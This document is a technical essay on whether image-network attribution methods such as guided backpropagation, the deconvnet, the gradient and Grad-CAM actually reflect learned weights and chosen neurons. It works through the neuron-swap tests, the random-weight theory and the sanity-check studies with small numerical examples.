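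*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that the gradient of a ReLU network is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for the paths by which a pixel raises the output and one for the paths by which it lowers the output. In the small unit, the raising paths give (1, 1, 0) and the lowering paths give (0, 1, 1), so the gradient is (1, 0, −1). The guided picture is (1, 1, 0), which for this unit equals the total for the raising paths. It is therefore correct as a map of excitation and misleads only if a viewer takes it as the net effect of each pixel.

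In deeper networks, even the map of excitation is incomplete. If a pixel suppresses a feature that suppresses the unit, that path raises the output under the theorem, because two negatives make a positive. Guided backpropagation drops that path at the first negative signal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network of this kind, in which a hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) suppresses the output y = 1 − h.

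If the inputs are x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, then h is 0.25 and y is 0.75. Setting x1 to zero raises h to 0.75 and lowers y to 0.25, so x1 supports the output. The gradient is (1, 1), but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both return (0, 0) because the signal at h is −1. Shrikumar and colleagues add that the gradient also fails when both inputs are 1, because the output is flat there.

Joshi and Guerzhoy's argument is reasonable if the aim is to give a viewer a short summary. It is weaker as an account of what drives a unit, because units are often selective because of suppression. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a banana unit, which must avoid responding to a duck's bill. They also examined a unit in a real network that detects curves of a particular orientation. Some photographs contained one curve that excited the unit and another, elsewhere in its field of view, that inhibited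 it. A picture of excitation alone would show the first curve but would not explain why the unit responded less strongly than that curve would suggest.

Their work also suggests that errors like the one on pixel 2 can occur in trained networks, not just in an invented example. They trained small networks to compute the absolute value of each of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, the networks had to represent several inputs on shared units, which is known as superposition. Each input then excited unrelated outputs and inhibited them enough to cancel the excitation. A method that keeps only the excitation would credit those unrelated inputs, just as guided backpropagation credits pixel 2.

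Hamblin and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation. Superposition is also harder to identify in a full-sized network, where nobody knows in advance which inputs are unrelated to a unit. They still found a sign of it in the deeper layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet network. The images that most strongly activated each unit differed almost entirely from unit to unit, but the images that produced the most combined excitation and inhibition were often the same across units. In those layers, pictures of what excites a unit may therefore show much that its inhibitory inputs cancel out.

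## Choosing a different neuron for the same image

If a picture shows what drives a particular neuron, choosing another neuron for the same image should usually change the picture. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tried this with the deconvnet, the gradient and a close relative of guided backpropagation, and the pictures hardly changed. They concluded that all three methods give a poor direct description of individual neurons, especially in deep layers.

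### Two inputs to every picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat a reconstruction as a function of two inputs, which we can write as R(s, r). The selector s is an array with a 1 at the chosen neuron and 0 everywhere else. The side information r is what the backward pass reuses from the forward pass. The deconvnet reuses only the pooling switches, while the gradient and guided backpropagation also reuse the ReLU masks.

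The side information is much larger than the selector. In the final layer of an ImageNet network, the selector is a choice among 1,000 neurons. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first pooling layer alone has 96 maps of 55 by 55 positions, or 290,400 switches, each recording one of nine positions. The strength of the chosen activation doesn't affect the pattern, because doubling it only doubles the brightness of the picture. The side information could therefore determine nearly everything a viewer sees, although these counts don't show that it does.

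### The swap

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, the network that set the 2012 ImageNet record, and saved the switches and masks. They held this side information fixed and changed only the selector. For each method, they made one picture from the most active neuron, one from a random neuron that gave a non-blank result, and one from a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, with no negative weights. They did this for the last pooling layer and the final layer, whose neurons give the class scores.

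The three pictures were nearly identical, especially in the final layer. The mixture is the strongest evidence against the reconstructions, because it doesn't correspond to any neuron, yet its picture looks like a good reconstruction of one.

Pictures from the last pooling layer cover a smaller part of the image than pictures from the final layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this comes from the neuron's receptive field, which depends on the network's architecture and not on its learned weights, so the smaller area doesn't show that the neuron has selected a region. When they amplified the faint values near the edges of one picture, the image's structure continued across the whole receptive field. This strengthens the suspicion that a plain disc around the neuron's position would have done well in the grey-square experiment.

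The test is limited because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the pictures by eye and printed only a few examples. They also could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's own version of the network, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus published. We therefore can't be sure that the original reconstructions were equally insensitive to the choice of neuron.

### Two small units with one picture

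The three-pixel example shows how two different neurons can get the same picture. The image (2, 1, 1) and the intermediate units h1 = 3 and h2 = 2 stay the same, but the network now has a second unit, b = ReLU(h1 − 0.5 × h2), with activation 3 − 1 = 2. Near this image, b equals x1 + 0.5 × x2 − 0.5 × x3, so its gradient is (1, 0.5, −0.5). Pixel 2 supports b but has no effect on a.

| | Unit a | Unit b |
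|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Fall in activation when each pixel is set to black | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0.5, −0.5) |

Guided backpropagation produces the same picture for both units because it passes the signal of 1 at h1 and sets the negative signal at h2 to zero, whether that signal is −1 or −0.5.

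Any active unit of the form ReLU(h1 − w × h2), with a positive w, has the guided picture (1, 1, 0). The unit's gradient is (1, 1 − w, −w). If w is 1.4, the unit is still active, but brightening pixel 2 lowers its activation, even though the guided picture shows pixel 2 as bright as pixel 1.

The deconvnet returns different pictures for a and b, but only because a receives input from the inactive h3 and b does not. Its picture of a is still wrong for every pixel, so a method can pass the swap test and be wrong. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) likewise treat a numerical version of the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation.

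### Measuring the change

Later researchers made this comparison numerically instead of by eye. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used a network called VGG16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. For each photograph, they made one map for the class the network scored highest and one for the class it scored lowest. In one example, these were a breed of corgi and the black widow spider. They calculated the correlation between the two maps' pixel rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

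Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer. This strongly supports Mahendran and Vedaldi, because the evidence for a corgi should look different from the evidence for a spider.

For the gradient, by contrast, the correlation was negative when Rebuffi and colleagues summed its values across the colour channels and kept the signs. They consider zero ideal, because the least likely class isn't in the photograph and its map should be uninformative. But a negative correlation seems acceptable for a sensitivity map, because a pixel that raises the corgi score may well lower the spider score, and a correct map should show this.

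The signs may help explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi saw so little change in the gradient pictures. The maps (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) are opposites, but they become identical if we drop the signs, as Simonyan and colleagues do. Even with the signs kept, a viewer could easily miss that light and dark are swapped in a noisy picture. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* also distinguishes the gradient from the two modified methods, which it describes as recovering the image.

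Methods that don't send a signal all the way to the pixels can also be insensitive to the chosen output. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, stops at a late layer and adds up its feature maps, weighting each one by its average gradient for the chosen class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped between the maps for each image's two most likely classes. On the ResNet-50 network, four of the five existing methods tested, including Grad-CAM, failed to meet the lenient standard of a median overlap below 50%.

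All five methods passed on another network, DenseNet-201, but four of them failed when Williamson and colleagues took the maps from a different late layer of that network. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the network and layer, so we should be careful about extending the AlexNet result to every reconstruction.

The choice of classes matters too. A network's top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the same ears and fur may be evidence for both. High overlap between their maps could then be correct. A better test would specify how the map should change. *ConEx* (2026) uses such a test from FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds. For each bird, the test uses two classes. Each class shares two parts with the bird, and the two pairs of parts don't overlap. Each class's map should give more weight to the parts that class shares with the bird than the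 other class's map does. A method fails if it ignores the choice of class or changes its map in the wrong direction.

### What the side information contains

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much of an image the switches and masks preserve. They adapted a method from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), which trains an inverse network to predict an image from another network's activations. Because the inverse network is trained to minimize the average squared error, its output tends towards the average of all the natural images that could have produced those activations, and details that the activations don't determine come out blurred.

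Mahendran and Vedaldi also gave their inverse networks side information. The reconstruction error with both switches and masks was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. Switches alone gave 36% less error than masks alone. Switches and masks therefore each contain information about the image that the other lacks, and switches contain more. Mahendran and Vedaldi don't report the error with neither, so we can't tell how much the side information adds to the activations.

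Switches that hold more information about the image don't necessarily matter more to a reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared eight backward procedures, combining two ways back through pooling with four ways back through a ReLU. Only the procedures that removed negative backward signals recovered clear edges. Sending signals to the centre of each pooling region, instead of to the recorded position, made the pictures only slightly less clear. With guided backpropagation's rule at the ReLUs, the picture without switches was arguably crisper than the ordinary deconvnet's. An inverse network can learn to use whatever the switches record, but a fixed backward procedure probably uses only some of it.

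Mahendran and Vedaldi explain why a random selector still produces a recognizable picture by analogy with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). In *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) set every amplitude in a photograph to the same value and kept the phases. Many features of the photograph were still recognizable. When they kept the amplitudes and discarded the phases, nothing recognizable was left.

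In the analogy, the side information corresponds to the phases. The switches record where filters responded most strongly, and removing negative backward signals preserves the sign of each response. Reversing a wave's sign is the same as shifting its phase by half a cycle. The selector affects only the strengths, so using a random one makes little visible difference.

This comparison is a helpful way to think about what may be happening, but it doesn't prove anything about neural networks. It also has exceptions in the Fourier case. Oppenheim and colleagues point out that a perfectly symmetrical image, whose phases are all zero, becomes a single bright dot when only its phases are kept.

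### Finding the object with any neuron

The gradient's pictures can be useful even if they depend little on the choice of neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the main object. For each photograph, they made a map from the most active class neuron and passed it to a segmentation program, which outlined the object. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true object by the total area the two covered. As a baseline, they gave the program the same fixed blob for every photograph.

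| Starting map (AlexNet) | Overlap score | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 82.82% |
| Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule | 55.57 | 82.31% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 75.85% |
| Fixed central blob | 46.27 | 78.97% |

The gradient did almost as well as an earlier system that scored 57.3 after training on marked objects. The deconvnet barely beat the blob on overlap and got a smaller share of pixels right. Since the deconvnet is the only one of the three methods that ignores the ReLU masks, Mahendran and Vedaldi infer that the masks are needed to separate an object from its background.

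More than half of the benchmark's 445 object categories were not among the 1,000 the networks had trained on. For photographs of objects in those categories, the networks had no matching class neuron, so the most active neuron must have stood for something else. The good overall scores suggest that the maps locate whatever object the network has responded to, whichever class neuron is chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi could have shown this more directly by also reporting scores for randomly chosen neurons.

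If a gradient map made from the "corgi" neuron outlines a dog, a map made from the "spider" neuron might outline the same dog, so the outline isn't evidence about either class neuron.

### When the neuron chose the image

Zeiler and Fergus have a reasonable defence. Their top-nine displays use the photographs that most excited each feature map, so the neuron's own activations determined which images supplied the switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi accept that the side information then indirectly specifies the neuron. If nine photographs that strongly excite a neuron all contain dog faces, nine pictures of dog faces do not mislead readers about what it responds to.

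But most of this evidence comes from the selection of the photographs, so someone who looked at the nine original patches would already have it. A reconstruction has to add something, such as which part of the patch mattered, and the swap test gives reason to doubt that it does. If another neuron at the same position would have produced nearly the same picture, the emphasis on the eyes and nose is not evidence that this neuron depends on them.

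The defence is stronger for middle layers, where the choice of neuron made somewhat more difference. It doesn't help when the neuron wasn't used to choose the image, for example when someone picks a photograph because the network misclassified it and then reconstructs a neuron to find out why.

Methods that search for an image to excite a neuron avoid this particular problem. They start from random noise and recompute the switches and masks as the image changes, so neither comes from a chosen photograph.

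A reader can therefore safely infer from a top-nine display that the nine patches strongly excite the feature map, and anything the patches share is a good guess about why. The reconstructions can suggest guesses that the patches alone do not, but they are weak evidence that those guesses are right. Even close agreement among the nine reconstructions may come from what the patches have in common.

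The grass map is the hardest case for a sceptic to explain, because the foreground objects in its patches presumably had edges too, and the reconstructions left them out. We could test whether the emphasis on grass depends on the chosen unit by reconstructing a different layer 5 unit at the same position in the same nine patches. If it does, the grass should fade and the foreground should appear. If the grass remained, the emphasis would come from the patches or the method. Neither Zeiler and Fergus nor Mahendran and Vedaldi report this comparison.

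## Why an untrained network can return a clear picture

The swap test suggests that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet return nearly the same picture whichever neuron we choose, but it doesn't show why. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that both methods are "essentially doing (partial) image recovery", meaning that they mostly return the input image. They derive this mathematically for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and argue less formally that it also holds for trained networks.

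### A network that has learned nothing

Their network has three layers: the input image, a convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a final layer that computes a score for each class. Let w be one of the filters, and let y be the patch of pixels that it covers at some position. Each class has its own weight V for every combination of filter and position. The score for a class is the sum, over all filters and positions, of

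V × ReLU(w · y)

All the weights in both layers are independent random draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Guided backpropagation starts at one class score and sends the signal V back to each hidden unit. It blocks the signal if V is negative or if the unit's filter did not respond to the patch (w · y ≤ 0). Each signal that gets through adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by V, to the patch's pixels. The picture of a patch is therefore a sum of the filters that responded to it, all with positive weights. Adding up the overlapping patches gives the full picture.

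### Why random filters add up to the image

A random filter that responds to a patch tends to resemble that patch. Every filter is the sum of a part proportional to the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the proportional part affects the response, so it must be a positive multiple of the patch in every filter that responds. The other part is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to the patch, so it cancels when we add up many filters.

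A patch of two pixels, y = (2, 1), is enough to show this. The filters (1, 3) and (3, −1) both give 5 on this patch. The filters (−1, −3) and (−3, 1) both give −5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Suppose the network has two copies of each filter, one with V = 1 and the other with V = −1.

| Method | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Filters that responded and have V = 1 | (4, 2) |
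| Gradient | Filters that responded, with V = 1 and V = −1 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | All filters with V = 1 | (0, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns exactly twice the patch. If a second class has the opposite value of V for every copy, guided backpropagation uses the other copies of the same two filters and again returns (4, 2).

In this example, the two copies of each filter cancel, so both class scores are zero for every image and no pixel drives either one. The gradient is correctly zero, but guided backpropagation still returns a perfect picture of the patch.

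I made these filters balance exactly, but large numbers of Gaussian filters do so approximately. If we count filters that did not respond as zero, the average filter is c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The average of V, with negative values set to zero, is also c/√(2π). Since V and the filters are independent, we can multiply the two averages, so each filter contributes on average

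c²/(2π) × y/‖y‖

This expression is the same for every class, so with enough filters the picture doesn't depend on which class we choose.

Dividing by ‖y‖ makes a bright patch and a dim patch with the same pattern equally strong in the picture. Nie and colleagues conclude that the picture approximates the image itself, but they do so by assuming that all patches have the same length and by ignoring the image's borders. Patches in real photographs differ in length because some areas are bright and others dark, so the theory predicts an image in which each pixel is divided by roughly the brightness of its surroundings.

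For example, suppose a long row of pixels is all 2 on the left and all 1 on the right, and patches are three pixels wide. Apart from a constant factor, the formula gives 1.7 far from the boundary on both sides, so the difference in brightness disappears. Across the boundary, the values are 1.7, 1.8, 2.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7, so the edge remains. This may be part of why guided pictures emphasize outlines.

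### Noise from the other two methods

The gradient keeps negative values of V, so the filters that responded tend to cancel instead of adding up to the patch. With random weights, the cancellation is never exact, and the remainder looks like noise. Nie and colleagues derive this result for a large number of filters, and calculate that the trace of the image left in the noise's statistics is negligible for images of ordinary size.

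The gradient map of an untrained network looks like noise, and it is accurate. The random weights determine which pixels raise the score when brightened and which lower it, and the gradient correctly gives the slope for each pixel. The guided backpropagation picture shows a recognizable cat, but it is a worse map of what the score is sensitive to.

The deconvnet blocks negative values of V, so it adds up all the filters with positive V, whether or not they responded. These filters also average to zero. Max pooling mostly limits the sum to filters that responded, because a zero is rarely the largest value in a pooling region and the pooling switch therefore usually points to a position where the filter responded. With pooling, the deconvnet adds up nearly the same kind of filters as guided backpropagation.

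Nie and colleagues' argument requires only that the filter nearly always responded at the positions max pooling selects. They make the stronger assumption that pooling very probably selects a position if and only if the filter responded there. This can't be right for a typical 2 by 2 region, because pooling selects only one of the four positions, while a random filter responds at about half of them. When the filter responded at none of the four, the deconvnet still sends a signal to one. Nie and colleagues suggest that mismatches between pooling and responses may cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

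Their experiments agree with the theory. They gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a random three-layer network with 256 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. Only guided backpropagation returned a readable picture. When they added max pooling, the deconvnet's picture became readable too, while the gradient's remained noise.

Depth makes little difference, because the signals that reach the first layer of a deep random network behave approximately like the random values of V in the small one, so the same averaging applies. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with VGG-16, a widely used image network with 16 layers of weights. When the weights were random, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced fine details of the photograph.

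### Small filters make the picture clear

The averages are accurate only with enough filters, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of values in a patch. For a 3 by 3 patch of a colour image, which has 27 values, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

Each unit in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input, which for VGG-16 is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. By the same rule, recovering the image would take more than 5,000 times as many units as the number of filters needed in the 3 by 3 case. When Nie and colleagues tried a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods returned noise. They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and used up to 70,000 hidden units, but guided backpropagation still produced a worse picture than it did with a convolutional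 network with 64 filters.

Much of the picture's clarity comes from small filters, which engineers choose before training begins. So a clear picture is not evidence that the network, let alone a particular neuron, has learned anything.

### From random weights to learned ones

After training, the weights are no longer independent random draws, so the theorem no longer applies. Nie and colleagues instead offer a two-part approximation for trained networks.

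Learned filters block some patches of the image. Many first-layer filters in a trained network detect edges, so a flat patch of sky or wall activates few of them and mostly disappears from the picture. Later convolutional layers block more patches. The same patches would be missing whichever class was chosen, but because they are often background, it looks as if the method has found the pixels that matter to the chosen class.

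Nie and colleagues compared guided pictures with the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbor from that pixel. The two looked very similar, except that the guided pictures also left out some of the background. So the learned filters affect the picture, and we can learn something from it about what they respond to as a group.

Second, the final layers hardly change the picture. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed into three fully connected layers. The guided picture for a class is a sum, with positive weights, of the guided pictures for the units in the first fully connected layer. If those units all have nearly the same picture, so does every class. As evidence, Nie and colleagues chose two units from that layer at random and showed that the histograms of their incoming weights were very similar.

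This evidence is weak by itself because a histogram shows how many weights have each value but not which inputs they connect to. A unit with weights (1, −1) and a unit with weights (−1, 1) have identical histograms but respond to opposite patterns. Similar histograms support the claim only if the weights are spread across the inputs almost at random, so that they average out as they do in the untrained network. That is plausible for a layer with thousands of inputs, but two units are not enough to establish it.

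### Three tests on VGG-16

Nie and colleagues got better evidence from partly trained networks. They loaded VGG-16's learned weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, the guided pictures lost more of the background. But once the learned weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading the rest made almost no difference. So the learned weights in the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores, had almost no effect on pictures that are supposed to explain those scores.

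They also tried the reverse, making one layer random in an otherwise trained network. Randomizing the first convolutional layer made the picture blurry. Randomizing a middle layer gave a clear picture that included much of the background, and randomizing a layer from the last convolutional group gave a clear picture with no background. Early layers thus affect the picture more than later ones.

Their second test measured how much the maps change between classes. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each, and calculated the distance between the maps (the square root of the sum of squared differences). On average, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, whether VGG-16 was trained or had random weights.

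The small distances are strong evidence against the two modified methods, since they cover many images and agree with the theory. The gradient's large distance is harder to interpret, because its maps in the random network are noise, and two unrelated samples of noise are also far apart. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), which used the same measure, gives another example of a misleading distance. With deep Taylor decomposition, the maps for two classes were sometimes almost identical, and in other cases they were far apart only because one of them was blank.

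In the third test, Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same. We should expect this if those two methods mostly return the image, which had hardly changed. Neither picture could help explain why the network's classification had changed.

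The panda test is weaker evidence about whether the gradient is right. Nie and colleagues take the change in the gradient map as confirmation that it highlights the pixels important to the classification. But a gradient map might also change after a tiny alteration that leaves the answer as "panda". They don't report a control in which they add equally small random noise to the photograph and check how much the map changes.

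### Does the gradient depend on the class?

Mahendran and Vedaldi agree with Nie and colleagues about guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, but not about the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient's pictures barely changed when they chose a different neuron, while Nie and colleagues found that its maps changed greatly when they chose a different class.

The difference in networks may partly explain the disagreement, since one team used AlexNet and the other used VGG-16. The choice of layer doesn't explain it, because Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the least change in the final layer, the one the other team tested.

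The difference in measures probably matters more. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few pictures by eye, and a viewer mainly notices which region stands out, whereas a distance also counts every change in the fine detail. Suppose two maps contain unrelated noise inside the same dog-shaped region and are blank elsewhere. A viewer would see the same dog in both, but if we scale both maps to length 1, the distance between them is about 1.4, the same as for two maps that mark completely different objects. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nie and colleagues also looked at gradient maps of a tabby cat and saw large changes between classes.

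Later measurements fall between the two positions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity score where 1 means identical. Methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, mostly scored very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their maps changed with the class but still had much in common. Li and colleagues also found the gradient more sensitive to the class than guided backpropagation, but less sensitive than occlusion.

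*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* gives an example of a partial change. Its test image contains a dog and a cat. The paper found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image was more sensitive to the class than other methods, but the resulting map for "cat" still highlighted both animals.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, agree with Mahendran and Vedaldi. They argue that the ReLU masks and pooling switches determine which units receive a signal, and that because these masks and switches are the same for every class, the maps for different classes must look alike. Their experiments tested a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the argument is weak for the gradient because two maps can use the same masks and still have different values. For the same image, the small units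 a and b have gradients of (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0.5, −0.5), although the backward pass uses the same record of active ReLUs for both.

Sixt and colleagues also reject the masks and switches as the cause, and comparing the gradient with guided backpropagation supports them. Both methods use the same masks and switches, so removing negative backward signals must be what makes the guided maps less dependent on the class. Removing these signals prevents the chosen class from cancelling much of the structure that the masks carry into the picture.

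The class most likely affects the gradient's signs and fine detail much more than it affects which region the gradient highlights.

### How far this applies to hidden units

Most of this evidence concerns class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus made reconstructions for units in convolutional layers. For an untrained network, the theory should apply to these hidden units with little change. The backward signals from a hidden unit are also random, so the filters should average out in the same way and return the part of the image in the unit's receptive field.

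The argument for trained networks relies on the fully connected layers, where each unit combines a very large number of inputs. It is harder to extend to convolutional layers, because each unit there has far fewer inputs and training may have given the weights a specific pattern, so the signals need not average out. In the partly trained networks, learned convolutional weights changed the picture. This fits the swap test, in which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw slightly more change in the last pooling layer than in the final layer.

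The grass map also suggests that the weights leading to a convolutional unit can affect its picture. The distance test could measure how large this effect usually is, but Nie and colleagues report the test's results only for classes.

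## Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation can return a clear picture of a cat from a network with random weights. In the same year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison of maps from trained and random networks into a test for any attribution method. A map fails the test if it stays the same when random weights replace the learned ones.

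The gradient passed this test and guided backpropagation failed. Many researchers took the failure as a reason to stop using it, but others have argued that the test proves less than it seems to. Adebayo and colleagues do not report testing the deconvnet, so the best evidence that its pictures can persist when the learned weights are replaced with random ones still comes from Nie and colleagues.

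### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran many of their tests on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. In cascading randomization, they first randomized the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores. They then worked downward one block at a time until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. They also randomized single layers and left the others as trained, to see which layers each method depends on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Drawing the random weights from a differently shaped distribution gave the same results.

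Another version of the test randomizes the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorized its training images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't explain how images relate to their labels. In the paper's example, maps that are the same whether a network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses for CT scans explain nothing about how a scan relates to a diagnosis.

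They compared maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, one with the signs of the scores and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the local pattern of light and dark, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check that high values were meaningful, they also compared real maps with random noise, and every measure was close to zero.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

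The study also covered Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by its average gradient for the chosen class. If the feature maps of the last convolutional layer are A1, A2 and so on, Grad-CAM computes

ReLU(weight 1 × A1 + weight 2 × A2 + …)

and stretches the result to the size of the image.

Suppose two feature maps have two positions each, A1 = (4, 0) and A2 = (0, 3), and the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is (2, −3), and the ReLU turns it into (2, 0), so the map highlights the left side. If the weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 1, the same feature maps give (0, 3), which highlights the right side.

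Grad-CAM maps are coarse because late feature maps have few positions. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation picture.

### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changed, but still credited most of the digit |
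| Gradient times input | Kept the look of the image, lost the signs | Kept the look of the image, signs changed |

Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when random weights replaced the learned ones, presumably because its fine detail comes from the guided picture. For both guided methods, it made little difference which single layer was random.

The clearest example is a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Adebayo and colleagues made one guided picture from the trained network and another from the same network with completely random weights. The two were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor looking at the bones in the first picture would learn nothing about how the network estimates age.

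Grad-CAM passed less clearly. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by that measure alone it would have failed too. Its maps are smooth and coarse, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

Gradient times input is an even clearer example of how much the measure matters. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the method's map. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image and multiplies the result by the input, behaved the same way.

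A row of four pixels shows how this can happen. Let the image be (0, 2, 1, 0), the trained network's gradient (3, 1, −1, 2) and the random network's gradient (−2, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying each gradient by the image gives (0, 2, −1, 0) for the trained network and (0, −2, 1, 0) for the random one. These maps are exact opposites, so they become identical when the signs are removed. The black pixels are zero in both maps because their value in the image is zero.

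Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the random network's map for a real explanation because the outline survives. That warning is fair, but the outline isn't an error. If contribution means a pixel's share of the output relative to black, a pixel that is already black contributes nothing in any network. A correct map of a white digit on a black background must therefore have the shape of the digit, whatever the weights are. Only the signs and sizes of the scores within that shape can show what the network has learned.

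### Edges that nobody trained

Like Nie and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. For three photographs, some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps, and those maps also changed least in the randomization tests. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that people expect the network to use, so a viewer can easily take edges in a map as confirmation that the map is right.

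To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single random 3-by-3-pixel filter across the image, applies a ReLU, and sums the responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions were active. In a flat area, neighbouring positions are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same across that area. At an edge, some positions are active and others are not, so the gradient changes.

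For example, a filter with the two weights (1, −2) applied to a row of six pixels, (3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1), gives the responses −3, −3, 1, −1 and −1. Only the filter position that straddles the edge is active, so the gradient map is (0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0), which marks only the two pixels on either side of the edge.

This map is also correct, because slightly brightening a pixel changes the output only if it is one of the two pixels beside the edge. A map that looks like an edge detector's output can therefore be correct, since a network with ReLUs and small filters may be most sensitive at edges. Some filters don't have this effect. With the weights (2, −1), all five positions are active, and the gradient is the same on both sides of the edge.

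The edge comparison is therefore good evidence that a map can look sensible without reflecting training, but weaker evidence that any particular map is false. The stronger evidence against guided backpropagation's maps is that they stay the same when the weights change.

### Photographs with only one thing in them

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps would then be alike even if the method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre.

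Yona and Greenfeld describe this in terms of causal inference. The researcher wants to know how the choice of network affects the map, but the task can hide that effect because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. They therefore compare trained and random networks on several tasks, including some designed so that the right map is known and differs from a picture of everything in the image.

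In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. The guided pictures highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both differed from the random network's picture.

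Another test used pairs of photographs from ten ImageNet categories, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label always came from the same five categories, which included espresso but not baboon. After training, the guided picture highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's picture highlighted both photographs. The gradient also passed these tests.

This refutes the claim that guided pictures never depend on learned weights. The evidence is a small number of example maps, but a few clear ones are enough to disprove complete independence.

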